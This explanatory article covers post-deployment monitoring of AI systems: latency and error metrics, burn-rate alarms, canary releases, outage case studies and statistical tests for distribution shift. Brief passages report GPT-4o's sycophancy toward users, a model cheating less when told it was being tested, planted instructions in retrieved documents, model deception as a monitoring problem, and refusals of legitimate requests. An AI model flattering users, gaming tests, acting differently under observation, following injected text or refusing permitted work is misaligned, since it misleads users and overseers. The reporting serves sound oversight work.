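# Monitoring AI systems after deployment: detecting anomalies, reducing capability automatically and keeping records for incident investigation

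## What monitoring a deployed AI system involves

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how it behaves while people use it, so that its operators can notice faults, limit the harm and later work out what happened. The system includes the model, the hardware that runs it, the routing that sends requests to that hardware, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the filters and any tools. Many such systems now work as agents, which act through tools over many steps, for example by running code or sending messages.

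Monitoring of deployed AI systems comes from software operations. By about 2008 programmers were building automated checks into the whole life of a product, an approach called DevOps, and engineers later adapted those checks to older kinds of machine learning. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report AI 800-4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) judge that the inherited tools cover only a small part of what more advanced systems need. They define monitoring broadly, as any measurement, continuous or not, of a system in at least partial working use. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the practical purpose as preventing harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automated safeguards or human review.

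### One request, step by step

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's assistant whether a flight can move to Friday and what the change will cost.

A router first sends the request to a server. Large services run several kinds of hardware in several configurations, so a request can land on a server set up for different work. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sent 16% of one model's requests in the worst hour to servers configured for much longer inputs, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. After routing, software places the system prompt ahead of the traveller's question. In this case, the system prompt might set a tone of voice and forbid promises of refunds. Small changes to its wording can make the output worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that in April 2026 a line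 capping the length of replies contributed to a drop in the quality of code from the company's programming agent.

Next the system searches the airline's documents and pastes the passages it finds into the model's input. The search may return last year's fare rules or miss the right page. If outsiders can edit any of those documents, a passage may also contain planted instructions, which the model may follow as though they came from the airline.

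The model takes in all this text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It may give a wrong price a high probability, and nothing in the computation marks the error. The sampling step then picks one token, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and higher settings give less probable tokens a larger chance. Faults in the serving software can disturb both steps. Anthropic had two more bugs that August, one that put stray Thai characters into English answers and another that made the sampler drop the most probable token.

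Filters, often smaller models, screen the question, the answer or both, and they can block a harmless exchange or pass a harmful one. Tools can also fail. To change a flight, for example, an assistant calls a booking system. The call may time out, the system may have changed its format since the assistant's release, or the assistant may cancel the old seat before securing the new one. In an agent, each tool result becomes part of the next input, so an early mistake can affect every later step.

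Unlike a time-out, most of the other faults do not show up as technical errors. The traveller promptly gets a fluent answer and the server logs a success, so an operator who measures only technical performance will miss these faults.

### From measurement to reconstruction

Operators measure the live service and compare the results with a baseline, which is a set of measurements from a period they have judged normal. An anomaly is a measurement that differs from the baseline by more than ordinary variation explains. A serious anomaly should raise an alarm, a signal that requires a named person or mechanism to respond within a set time. The response may be a capability reduction, a deliberate limit on what the running system can do, ranging from slower service to a full stop. A person can order the reduction, or it can be imposed by a trigger, a rule that acts without waiting for a person.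 Operators may also carry out a rollback, a return to an earlier version of the model, prompt or software. The system must already be storing interaction records, which are accounts of individual requests, before anything goes wrong so that investigators can later reconstruct the failure.

OpenAI went through much of this sequence in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and that staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the next two days. By Sunday the fault was clear, and late that night they changed the system prompt, which removed much of the bad effect. On Monday they began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing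 new problems.

### Why tests before release are not enough

The GPT-4o update generally scored well on OpenAI's evaluation datasets, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, where a small group tries the new version. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the scores and the A/B results, neither of which measured sycophancy.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, consider such gaps typical. They think most safety evaluations cover too little, represent real use poorly and are recognisable as tests. Coverage is hard because faults can be rare. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 5,000 conversations has a 95% chance of missing it, while a service that handles ten million conversations a day will produce about a hundred examples a day.

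How easily a model can recognise an evaluation has a less predictable effect. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety evaluations and in comparable production situations. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

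peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a model that behaved better when told of a test. On a task built to tempt it into cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% once the prompt opened with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% and 53%). That opening line disclosed something of what the benchmark measured, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to. peralice's result is also tentative, since it rests on one environment and a couple of days' work. Still, an operator cannot assume that a test errs on the safe side: OpenAI's evaluations made agents look worse than they were in use, and a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could make it look better.

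To narrow the gap between pre-launch tests and real use, OpenAI takes recent conversations with a deployed model, removes the old answers, generates new ones with the candidate model and counts the failures. With GPT-5 models, the method predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. This is probably the best substitute for live data available before launch. But the conversations come from people using the previous model, so they cannot include uses that emerge only with the new one, and developers still have to measure failures on live traffic to confirm the forecast.

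Even a perfectly representative test would not show everything a system might do once deployed, because the same input can produce different outputs. Above temperature zero, the sampler makes random choices. At temperature zero, the output should be fixed, but in practice it often varies. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again, but adding the two fours first gives a total that rounds to 1,010. Servers process requests in batches, and the software chooses its order of addition partly by the size of the batch, so a request's answer can depend on how busy the server is. In a 2025 paper quoted by Willison (2025), Horace He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main cause of the variation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning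 Buy* (2026) describes how a difference in the last digit is enough to swap two tokens with nearly equal scores. The model then continues from a different word, which can change the rest of the text.

*The Unseen Variable* summarises a test in which He's group ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large Qwen model and got 80 different completions. With software that keeps the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 matched. This software runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its version, compared with 61.5% for the original. Because identical requests can produce different outputs, a single passed test is weak evidence about the next identical request, and an investigator who repeats a failed request may see it succeed.

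Finally, a deployed system keeps changing after it is tested. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, all under the same model name. Operators edit prompts and adjust filters, and the documents and outside tools a system uses change without the operator's involvement. One attendee at NIST's workshops said it was hard to adapt to vendors' rapid releases and to make sure, before anyone turned on new features, that they could be monitored.

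### Baselines, percentiles and two kinds of error

Telling a real change from chance requires some basic statistics. A percentile describes a set of values by rank. If the 95th percentile of response time is eight seconds, 95 of every 100 requests finish within eight seconds and five take longer. The average can look acceptable even when those five requests take a minute each.

Sampling variation is the variation in results that arises by chance when reviewers check only some of the cases. ("Sampling" here does not refer to how the model chooses tokens.) Suppose reviewers grade 500 answers a day, and 2% were bad during the baseline period. They should expect an average of 10 bad answers a day, but the count will vary. For *n* independent answers, each with probability *p* of being bad, the standard deviation of the count, its typical distance from the average, is √(*np*(1 − *p*)), which is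 about 3.1 here. On roughly 19 normal days in 20, the count falls within two standard deviations of the average, between 4 and 16, so 14 bad answers in one day is very weak evidence that the system has changed.

Larger samples make small changes in the rate of bad answers easier to detect. If the true rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, reviewers who check 500 answers a day will see two or three more bad ones, which they cannot distinguish from chance. Reviewers who check 50,000 a day would see about 1,250 instead of the expected 1,000, a difference of eight standard deviations.

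Wherever the operator sets the threshold, two errors remain possible. A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing is wrong; a missed detection is a real fault that raises none. With 500 graded answers the trade looks like this:

| Alarm sounds at | False alarms, true rate still 2% | Missed detections, true rate doubled to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 bad answers | about 1 day in 40 | about 1 day in 5 |
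| 20 bad answers | about 1 day in 300 | nearly half of days |

An operator who gets one false alarm in 40 days from checking one measurement once a day should expect about 60 a day from applying the same rule every hour to 100 separate measurements, because that makes 2,400 checks a day. Ordinary variation in real traffic is also wider than the formula suggests, because one customer may send thousands of nearly identical requests, and the answers to them will tend to be good or bad together.

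### What practitioners told NIST

These calculations need a baseline, a threshold and a way to tell which answers are bad. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners struggled with all three. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one for 157 attendees from NIST's AI Consortium. It also reviewed 87 papers, after starting with 23. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the report divides the field into six categories.

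| Category | Question | A difficulty practitioners or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting gradual decline |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Users ignore surveys, or only the unhappy reply |
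| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour by the model |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Defining measures of benefit |

The report's evidence consists of opinions and published excerpts. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes, and the report does not estimate how many operators have a given problem. The report is a good guide to what people in the field found hard as of mid-2025.

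Attendees asked whether anyone had established baselines, and they wanted agreed "deviation thresholds" that would prompt a review or a correction. Correct answers to compare against were also scarce. One paper in the review describes such labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. The airline may not learn that its assistant misquoted a fee until the traveller complains, and a request to summarise a contract may have no single correct answer.

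The router, model server, filters and booking system may each keep separate logs, which someone has to combine to trace a single request. This is harder with agents because, according to another paper in the review, communication delays prevent anyone from recording the state of every agent in a large system at the same instant.

Attendees were just as unsure about what happens after detection. One found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others asked who was responsible for putting incidents right and who would have the power to act on a finding.

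## Watching latency and error rates

Response times and error counts are the easiest things to measure in a deployed system, because software can record both without judging whether an answer is right. Both are harder to measure for language models. An answer arrives piece by piece, so a single request has several response times, and many failures occur in responses that the server logs as successes.

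### How long a user waits

A request first waits in a queue for a place on a server. The model then processes the whole input in a phase called prefill, which ends with the first token of the answer, and generates the remaining tokens one after another. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, set out the usual measures:

- Time to first token runs from the request's arrival to the first token, so it includes the queue and prefill.
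- Time between tokens is the gap before each later token. About six tokens a second matches typical reading speed.
- Time per output token is the average of those gaps.
- Time to last token covers the whole request.

*A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) calculates latency from the time *s* when the user's software sends a request and the times *c*₀ to *c*ₙ₋₁ when the *n* tokens arrive. The time to first token is *c*₀ − *s*, and the time per output token is (*c*ₙ₋₁ − *c*₀)/(*n* − 1). An answer of 101 tokens that starts after 0.8 seconds and ends after 2.8 seconds therefore has a time per output token of 20 milliseconds.

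If the time to first token rises but later tokens arrive as fast as before, the likely cause is a queue or longer inputs. According to Agrawal and colleagues, a 32,000-token prompt needs four times the computation of a 16,000-token prompt. Unless operators compare requests of similar length, they may mistake a customer's switch to longer documents for a fault. Reasoning models generate working before they answer, and the user may not see it. Their first token may come quickly while the screen stays blank, so *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) also records the time to the first visible token.

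The delays an operator notices depend on which percentile they track. Suppose 980 of 1,000 answers start after half a second and 20 start after 30 seconds. The average is 1.09 seconds and the 95th percentile is half a second, so neither shows the 30-second delays, but the 99th percentile does.

Dividing total response time by the length of the answer can also hide delays. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two requests each wait ten seconds in a queue and then produce a token every 20 milliseconds. One answer has 10 tokens and the other has 1,000. Total time per token is 1.02 seconds for the first and 0.03 seconds for the second, although both users waited the same ten seconds for their answers to start.

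The same group measured speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Compared with ordinary decoding, the median time per output token fell by a factor of 1.3, but the 99th percentile rose by a factor of 1.16 because rejected drafts waste time. An operator who watched only the median would have missed that increase.

### Total time for an agent's task

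An agent's user mostly cares about the time from the request to the finished task. Rare delays add up over many steps. If 1% of model calls are slow, independently of one another, an agent that makes 50 calls in a row has a 39% chance of at least one slow call.

Much of an agent's latency may come from outside the model. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) attributes between 13% and 48% of total latency to tools, depending on the agent software and the tasks, with the slowest tool calls taking orders of magnitude longer than typical ones. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, found that tools and their environments accounted for most of the latency, or about as much as the model, in five of ten applications. Their production data also contained sessions that sat idle for minutes or hours between steps. An operator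 therefore needs separate timings for the model, each tool and idle periods, so that time when the user is away isn't mistaken for a slow agent.

Even with those separated, total task time is an unstable baseline. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, gave a coding agent identical requests twice, at the same times and with the same random seed. The number of model calls per request differed between the runs by 12.9 on average, about three quarters of the mean. Over a two-hour window, average latency was 25% lower in the second run and the 95th percentile was 30% lower, though nobody had changed anything. At that traffic level (4.5 requests a minute), a 25% shift in two-hour average latency is weak evidence of a fault.

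### Errors with and without a code

Web servers attach a status code to each response. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s usually mean a problem with the request, and those in the 500s mean a server failure. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 severe incidents in Microsoft's model-serving systems between April and June 2025. Code 500, a general internal error, accounted for about 74% of them, time-outs (408) for 10%, unavailable servers (503) for 9% and excess requests (429) for 3%.

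The status code recorded for a request depends on where the operator measures it. In one case, the front end timed out on long requests and returned a 408, while the back-end server kept processing them and eventually logged a 200. A chart drawn from the back-end log would have shown these requests as successes, even though the users had received no answer. Keeping the connection active during long requests, for example by streaming the answer, cut one customer's rate of 408 errors from 2.72% to 0.47% within a month.

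Other failures produce no error code at all unless the operator adds a check for them.

| Failure | What happens | How software can count it |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated output | The answer hits a length limit and stops part-way | Record why each answer ended |
| Malformed output | Another program cannot read the answer | Parse every structured answer and count failures |
| Failed tool call | The tool's error message goes into the model's next input as text | Log tool results separately from model responses |
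| Endless loop | The agent repeats steps without getting anywhere | Count steps, and repeated calls with the same arguments |
| Unexpected refusal | The model or a filter turns down a legitimate request | Track the share of refusals for each kind of request |

The loop is easy to miss because each model call succeeds. A time limit on single calls will not stop it, so the operator needs to limit the steps, time or money a whole task may use. Refusals are harder to monitor. Software can count them, but a person has to judge whether the model should have answered.

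In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. In 14.5% of the severe incidents they analysed, the service returned invalid output without an error. This total comprised poor answers (10.7%) and faulty filters (3.8%), some of which blocked valid prompts. Across the wider set, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, against 13.7% for other cloud services. Part of the gap is probably because the generative AI services were newer, with 45.9% still in development or preview. In Ranganathan and colleagues' later sample, monitors caught about 74% of incidents before customers reported them, but that sample covers only severe incidents. Both studies count only incidents that somebody noticed, so they are likely to understate silent failures.

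### Error budgets and burn rates

Operators who track the error rate also have to decide when to wake someone. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's site reliability workbook, starts from a service-level objective (SLO), a target for the share of requests that must succeed over a set period. The share allowed to fail is the error budget. With a target of 99.9% over 30 days, a service that handles ten million requests in that time may fail 10,000 of them.

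An operator might count a request as good only if its first token arrives within two seconds, or only if its output parses. This definition matters more than the arithmetic that follows, because a truncated answer that counts as good doesn't count against the error budget.

An alarm that goes off whenever the error rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1% is too sensitive. Ten minutes at that rate use only 0.02% of the monthly error budget, and Google points out that such an alarm could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its target.

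A better rule uses the burn rate, which is the current error rate divided by the rate the target allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. Google suggests paging an engineer when a service has used 2% of its budget in an hour. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so the threshold is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4. That is an error rate of 14.4 × 0.1%, or 1.44%, which would use up the budget in 50 hours.

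With only a one-hour window, this rule keeps the alarm on long after a fault is repaired. If 15% of requests fail for ten minutes, for example, the hourly average passes the 1.44% threshold after nearly six minutes, which is reasonable, but stays above it for almost an hour after the repair because the failures remain in the window. During that time, engineers cannot tell from the alarm whether the repair worked, and a second fault would not trigger a new alarm. A five-minute window would clear within five minutes, but on its own it would page people for brief faults that use less than 0.2% of the error budget. Google therefore requires both windows to exceed the threshold, so the alarm sounds only when the damage is significant and still going on.

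Slower losses get longer windows and a gentler response:

| Budget used | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | Page an engineer |
| 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | Page an engineer |
| 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | Open a ticket for working hours |

These are starting values, and some AI services need different ones. On an internal assistant that gets ten requests an hour, one failure uses 13.9% of the error budget for a 99.9% target, so the alarm would page someone for every error. Google's remedies include sending artificial requests to supply more data, grouping related services and lowering the target. However, a loose target can prevent the alarm from sounding at all. If an operator requires only 90% of an agent's tasks to finish, the burn rate cannot exceed 10 even when every task fails, which is too low to trigger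 an alarm set at 14.4.

Totals can also hide a fault that is severe for a few users. About 96% of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied affected a single endpoint, one of the addresses through which customers reach a model. OpenAI notes on status pages such as *Elevated errors in ChatGPT* (2026) that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, and that availability may differ for individual customers. Operators should keep a separate budget for each important model and endpoint, although this creates more alarms to manage.

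### Trying a change on a small share of traffic

Most incidents at Google start with a new software version or configuration, according to Google's *Canarying Releases*, another chapter of the workbook. A canary release limits the damage by applying a change to a small share of live traffic (the canary) while the rest (the control) stays on the old version. If the canary does clearly worse than the control, the operator rolls the change back.

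In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of its requests. If it receives 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is 1%. Limiting its traffic protects users but makes the fault hard to see. Against a 99.9% target, a 1% error rate is a burn rate of 10, so the one-hour alarm would not go off and the six-hour alarm would take more than three and a half hours to go off. If the operator labels each measurement with the version that served the request, the new version's 20% error rate is visible next to the old version's rate of almost zero.

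The canary and control groups should run at the same time. Comparing Monday's new version with Sunday's old one mixes the effect of the change with the difference between a working day and a weekend. The canary also needs enough requests to distinguish a rise in failures from chance. If the control fails 0.1% of the time and the canary's true rate is 0.3%, 1,000 canary requests will produce about three failures instead of the usual one, a difference that could easily be chance.

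Google advises choosing at most a dozen measurements, preferably ones that users would notice, such as failures and latency. Processor use is less suitable because it varies too much for reasons that don't harm users. Google also suggests leaving out HTTP status codes in the 400s, since people generate them by mistyping an address. That advice works badly for language models because it would discard the time-outs and rate limits behind 21 of the 156 Microsoft incidents.

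Agents need longer trials. For slow jobs such as video encoding, Google recommends that the canary last at least as long as one unit of work and that the same group handle every stage of it. By the same logic, an agent that takes three hours to finish a task needs a trial of more than three hours, and one version should run every step of the task. The canary and control groups may still share databases or caches, so a bad canary can harm the control. The difference between them then shrinks because both get worse, so operators should also check each group against the service's fixed targets.

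There is little evidence on how many incidents canaries prevent. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, but this is one company's judgement about a conventional service.

### When monitoring caused the outage

On 11 December 2024, an attempt to improve monitoring took down ChatGPT, OpenAI's programming interface and its video product Sora. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* traces the failure to a new telemetry service, which collects measurements from other software.

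OpenAI ran its systems on hundreds of clusters of machines managed by Kubernetes, a program that assigns work to computers. Each cluster had a control plane for administration and a data plane that ran models and other workloads. The telemetry service's configuration made every machine send resource-intensive queries to the control plane, and each query used more resources in larger clusters. In the largest clusters, thousands of machines sent these queries at once and overwhelmed the control plane.

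The data plane should have kept running. But services found one another through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses, and DNS in these clusters depended on the control plane. Each machine cached recent addresses, so requests kept succeeding until those addresses expired over the next 20 minutes.

Because of that delay, the checks on the rollout missed the problem. The day before, engineers had tested the change on a cluster too small to show it. They had also checked how much processor time and memory the new service would use, but not the load it would put on the control plane. The rollout to all clusters ran from 2:51 to 3:20 p.m., while engineers watched the health of services that were still using cached addresses. To catch the problem, a canary would have needed a large cluster, a measurement of control-plane load and a wait longer than the life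 of the cache.

Alarms sounded at 3:13, three minutes before customers noticed trouble, and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16. They knew they had to remove the telemetry service, but that required the control plane, and the overload had locked them out of it. They shrank clusters, blocked new administrative queries and added control-plane servers at the same time until they regained enough access to remove the service. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38, more than four hours after customers first noticed trouble.

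OpenAI promised to roll out changes in phases while checking clusters as well as services, to provide emergency access to the control plane, and to make the data plane less dependent on the control plane. The case is a strong argument for treating changes to monitoring software like any other risky change, and for giving engineers a way to switch that software off that does not depend on the systems it can overload.

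### Wrong answers from a healthy service

The airline assistant could quote last year's fare rules all month without using any of its error budget. A canary release would not catch the error, because the old and new versions read the same documents and quote the same wrong price. Some faults even reduce latency, because a model that wrongly refuses more requests or leaves out half of what the user needs tends to finish sooner and free the server for the next request.

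## Detecting shifts in inputs and outputs

An operator who cannot check every answer can still compare this week's questions and answers with those from the baseline period. A change in their statistical make-up is called a distribution shift. Looking for one does not require knowing the correct answers, so it takes much less work than grading. However, many shifts are harmless, and some serious faults produce no shift.

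### What can change, and when it matters

Suppose three things change for the airline's assistant in December. More travellers ask about skis, which changes the inputs. A developer edits the system prompt and the answers get shorter, which changes the outputs. The airline also raises its fee for changing a flight, but the documents the assistant searches still list the old fee. Travellers ask the same question about the fee and get the same answer as before, but the answer is now wrong because the relation between input and correct answer has changed.

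*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) defines two standard kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, *P*(*X*), changes, but the correct answer to any given input does not. In label shift, the mix of correct answers, *P*(*Y*), changes, but the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. A flu season is roughly a label shift, since more patients have flu but each has the usual symptoms. If the virus also mutates and causes new symptoms, neither definition fits. Real shifts are often mixed like this. Concept drift usually means a change in *P*(*Y* | *X*), the correct answer given the input, as with the airline's new fee.

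Whether a change in inputs does harm depends on which inputs the system handles badly. Suppose the assistant gets 2% of baggage questions wrong and 10% of refund questions. If refund questions rise from 20% to 40% of traffic, the overall error rate rises from 3.6% to 5.2%. If they fall to 5%, the error rate drops to 2.4%. If the assistant were equally good at both, the mix would make no difference.

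Concept drift is the reverse case, in which the correct answers change but the questions don't. After the fee changes, users ask the same questions and the system gives the same answers, but every answer about the fee is now wrong. Comparing questions or answers with earlier ones can't reveal this, so the operator needs up-to-date correct answers to check the system's answers against.

### Four ways to compare old data with new

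The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring, where lenders use it to check whether this year's applicants resemble those on whom they built a model. It sorts the data into classes and compares each class's share in the baseline, *b*, with its share now, *c*:

PSI = Σ (*c* − *b*) × ln(*c*/*b*)

Here is the calculation for answer lengths that move from 50/30/20% to 40/30/30%:

| Answer length | Baseline | Now | *c* − *b* | ln(*c*/*b*) | Product |
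|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |

The products add up to 0.063. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual thresholds, under which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2 instead. By either standard, 0.063 is no cause for concern, although the share of long answers has grown by half.

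These thresholds also fail to account for the amount of data. The statisticians Yurdakul and Naranjo showed that the index, suitably rescaled, follows a chi-squared distribution when nothing has changed, and they recommend thresholds based on it. With three classes and *n* answers in each period, the index exceeds about 12/*n* by chance in one comparison out of 20. That is 0.12 for 100 answers and 0.012 for 1,000. A value of 0.063 is therefore unremarkable with 100 answers but almost impossible by chance with 1,000. With 100,000 answers the threshold falls to 0.00012, and the test will flag differences too small to matter, so an operator needs to consider the size of a shift as well as whether it is real.

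The index becomes infinite if a class is empty in one period. A single call to a tool that the assistant never used during the baseline would cause this, so operators merge rare classes or add a small count to every class.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test avoids classes. For every possible value *z*, it takes the share of old data at or below *z*, *F*ₒₗₔ(*z*), and the same share of new data, and finds the largest gap between them:

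*D* = max |*F*ₒₗₔ(*z*) − *F*ₙₑw(*z*)|

In the example, 50% of the old answers and 40% of the new ones are short, so *D* is at least 0.1. With 1,000 answers in each period, chance alone produces a *D* above 0.061 about one time in 20, so this test would also report a change. The test handles one measurement at a time. If an operator runs it on 32 measurements, the usual precaution is to divide the accepted false-alarm rate by 32, which is called the Bonferroni correction.

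Text does not reduce easily to single measurements, so operators first turn each question or answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares the two collections as wholes. It uses a similarity score *k*, which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = average *k*(old, old) + average *k*(new, new) − 2 × average *k*(old, new)

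If texts from the same period have an average similarity of 0.60 and texts from different periods 0.55, then MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − (2 × 0.55) = 0.10. To check whether chance could explain this difference, software pools the old and new texts, splits them at random and recalculates MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of those 1,000 splits give a value at least as large as the real one, the probability of such a result by chance is about 1.2%. The calculation compares every pair of texts, so 10,000 old and 10,000 new texts require about 200 million comparisons.

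Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) give some evidence in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* that embeddings capture real differences in text. They studied a standard collection of tweets in which software had labelled the training set and people had chosen the test set by hand. Many pre-trained models represented the two sets differently, which suggests that the test score is a biased measure of how well a model learned from the training set.

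The last method is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. It learns from half of the data and then guesses whether each item in the other half is old or new. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. On 1,000 held-out texts, 540 correct guesses are 2.5 standard deviations above the expected 500, which is fairly good evidence of a shift. The operator can also read the texts that the classifier most confidently labelled as new.

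### How well the comparisons work

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran the first broad comparison of these methods. They took two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals), and altered the test images in ten ways, such as by adding noise, rotating them or removing most examples of one class. They varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%), and gave each method between 10 and 10,000 images. Because raw images contain thousands of numbers, they tried several ways of condensing the images first. The table shows how often some of the methods detected a shift.

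| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on an image classifier's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on images condensed by an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method is convenient because it uses the classifier's output probabilities, which anyone running a classifier already has. Small changes were still hard to detect. Even with 10,000 images, the best method detected faint noise only 10% of the time.

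The experiments also produced harmless shifts. In one, the model was trained on objects photographed from one side and tested on them from the other. The tests correctly detected a shift, but the model's accuracy did not suffer. The original MNIST collection also contains a shift, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. To tell harmless shifts from harmful ones, Rabanser's group used the old-versus-new classifier to pick the most unusual images, obtained correct labels for those alone and checked the model's accuracy on them. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images.

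Later work supports using output probabilities but weakens the case for using embeddings by default. One comparison in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) scores methods on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation of shifted from normal data. With 500 images, KS tests on output probabilities scored 100%. On embeddings, KS tests scored 27% and MMD 31%, both worse than guessing. The paper's own method did better than KS tests on output probabilities when samples were very small, scoring 70% to their 42% with ten images.

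The largest recent study comes from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the older results with average deviations of three to five percentage points. They then used artificial data streams in which the inputs keep the same distribution and only the relation between input and answer changes. PSI and other tests that examine one input at a time detected no change in four of the five families of streams, and succeeded in the fifth only because of a quirk in the software that generated it. MMD and related methods detected the change in all five, but they used the correct answer for every case as well as the inputs, so an operator without correct answers cannot use them this way.

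Next, the Trendyol team added artificial labels to 137.5 million rows of real data, changed some of the labels part-way through and scanned the data in 50 blocks. Three of the five tests raised alarms on 98% to 100% of the blocks the team had not altered. The KS test failed mainly because of columns of identification numbers. The team had compared the first rows of each block instead of random ones, and the identification numbers differed from block to block for reasons unrelated to the labels.

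A faster approximation of MMD did much better once the team had set its threshold from 29 unchanged blocks. When the team altered 5% to 10% of the labels, this method flagged about 80% of the affected blocks and 3% of the others. The 3% somewhat understates the false-alarm rate, because it includes some of the blocks used to set the threshold. When the team altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels, the method flagged almost none of the affected blocks, even with 2.75 million rows in each. Default thresholds were useless, so operators should run any of these tests on several normal weeks before trusting its alarms.

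### Watching the same measurement every day

All these methods compare two fixed sets of data, but monitoring is continuous, so the operator has to choose a baseline to compare new data with. A fixed baseline reveals slow drift but also flags normal seasonal changes, such as those at Christmas. A moving baseline, such as the previous week, adapts to the season but can miss a decline that is small in any one week.

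Whichever baseline the operator chooses, false alarms accumulate with repeated checks, even if each check uses all the data collected so far. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated 1,000 sequences of results and recalculated an ordinary statistical bound each time new data arrived. At any single check, the bound was wrong in 10% of sequences, as designed, but the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%. The estimate fluctuates as data arrives, so each additional check is another chance to test it when it is far from the true value.

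An operator could allow each successive test a smaller share of the permitted error, for example by halving it each time. If the total permitted error were 10%, the tenth test would have a limit of about 0.01%, and only a very large change would meet that limit.

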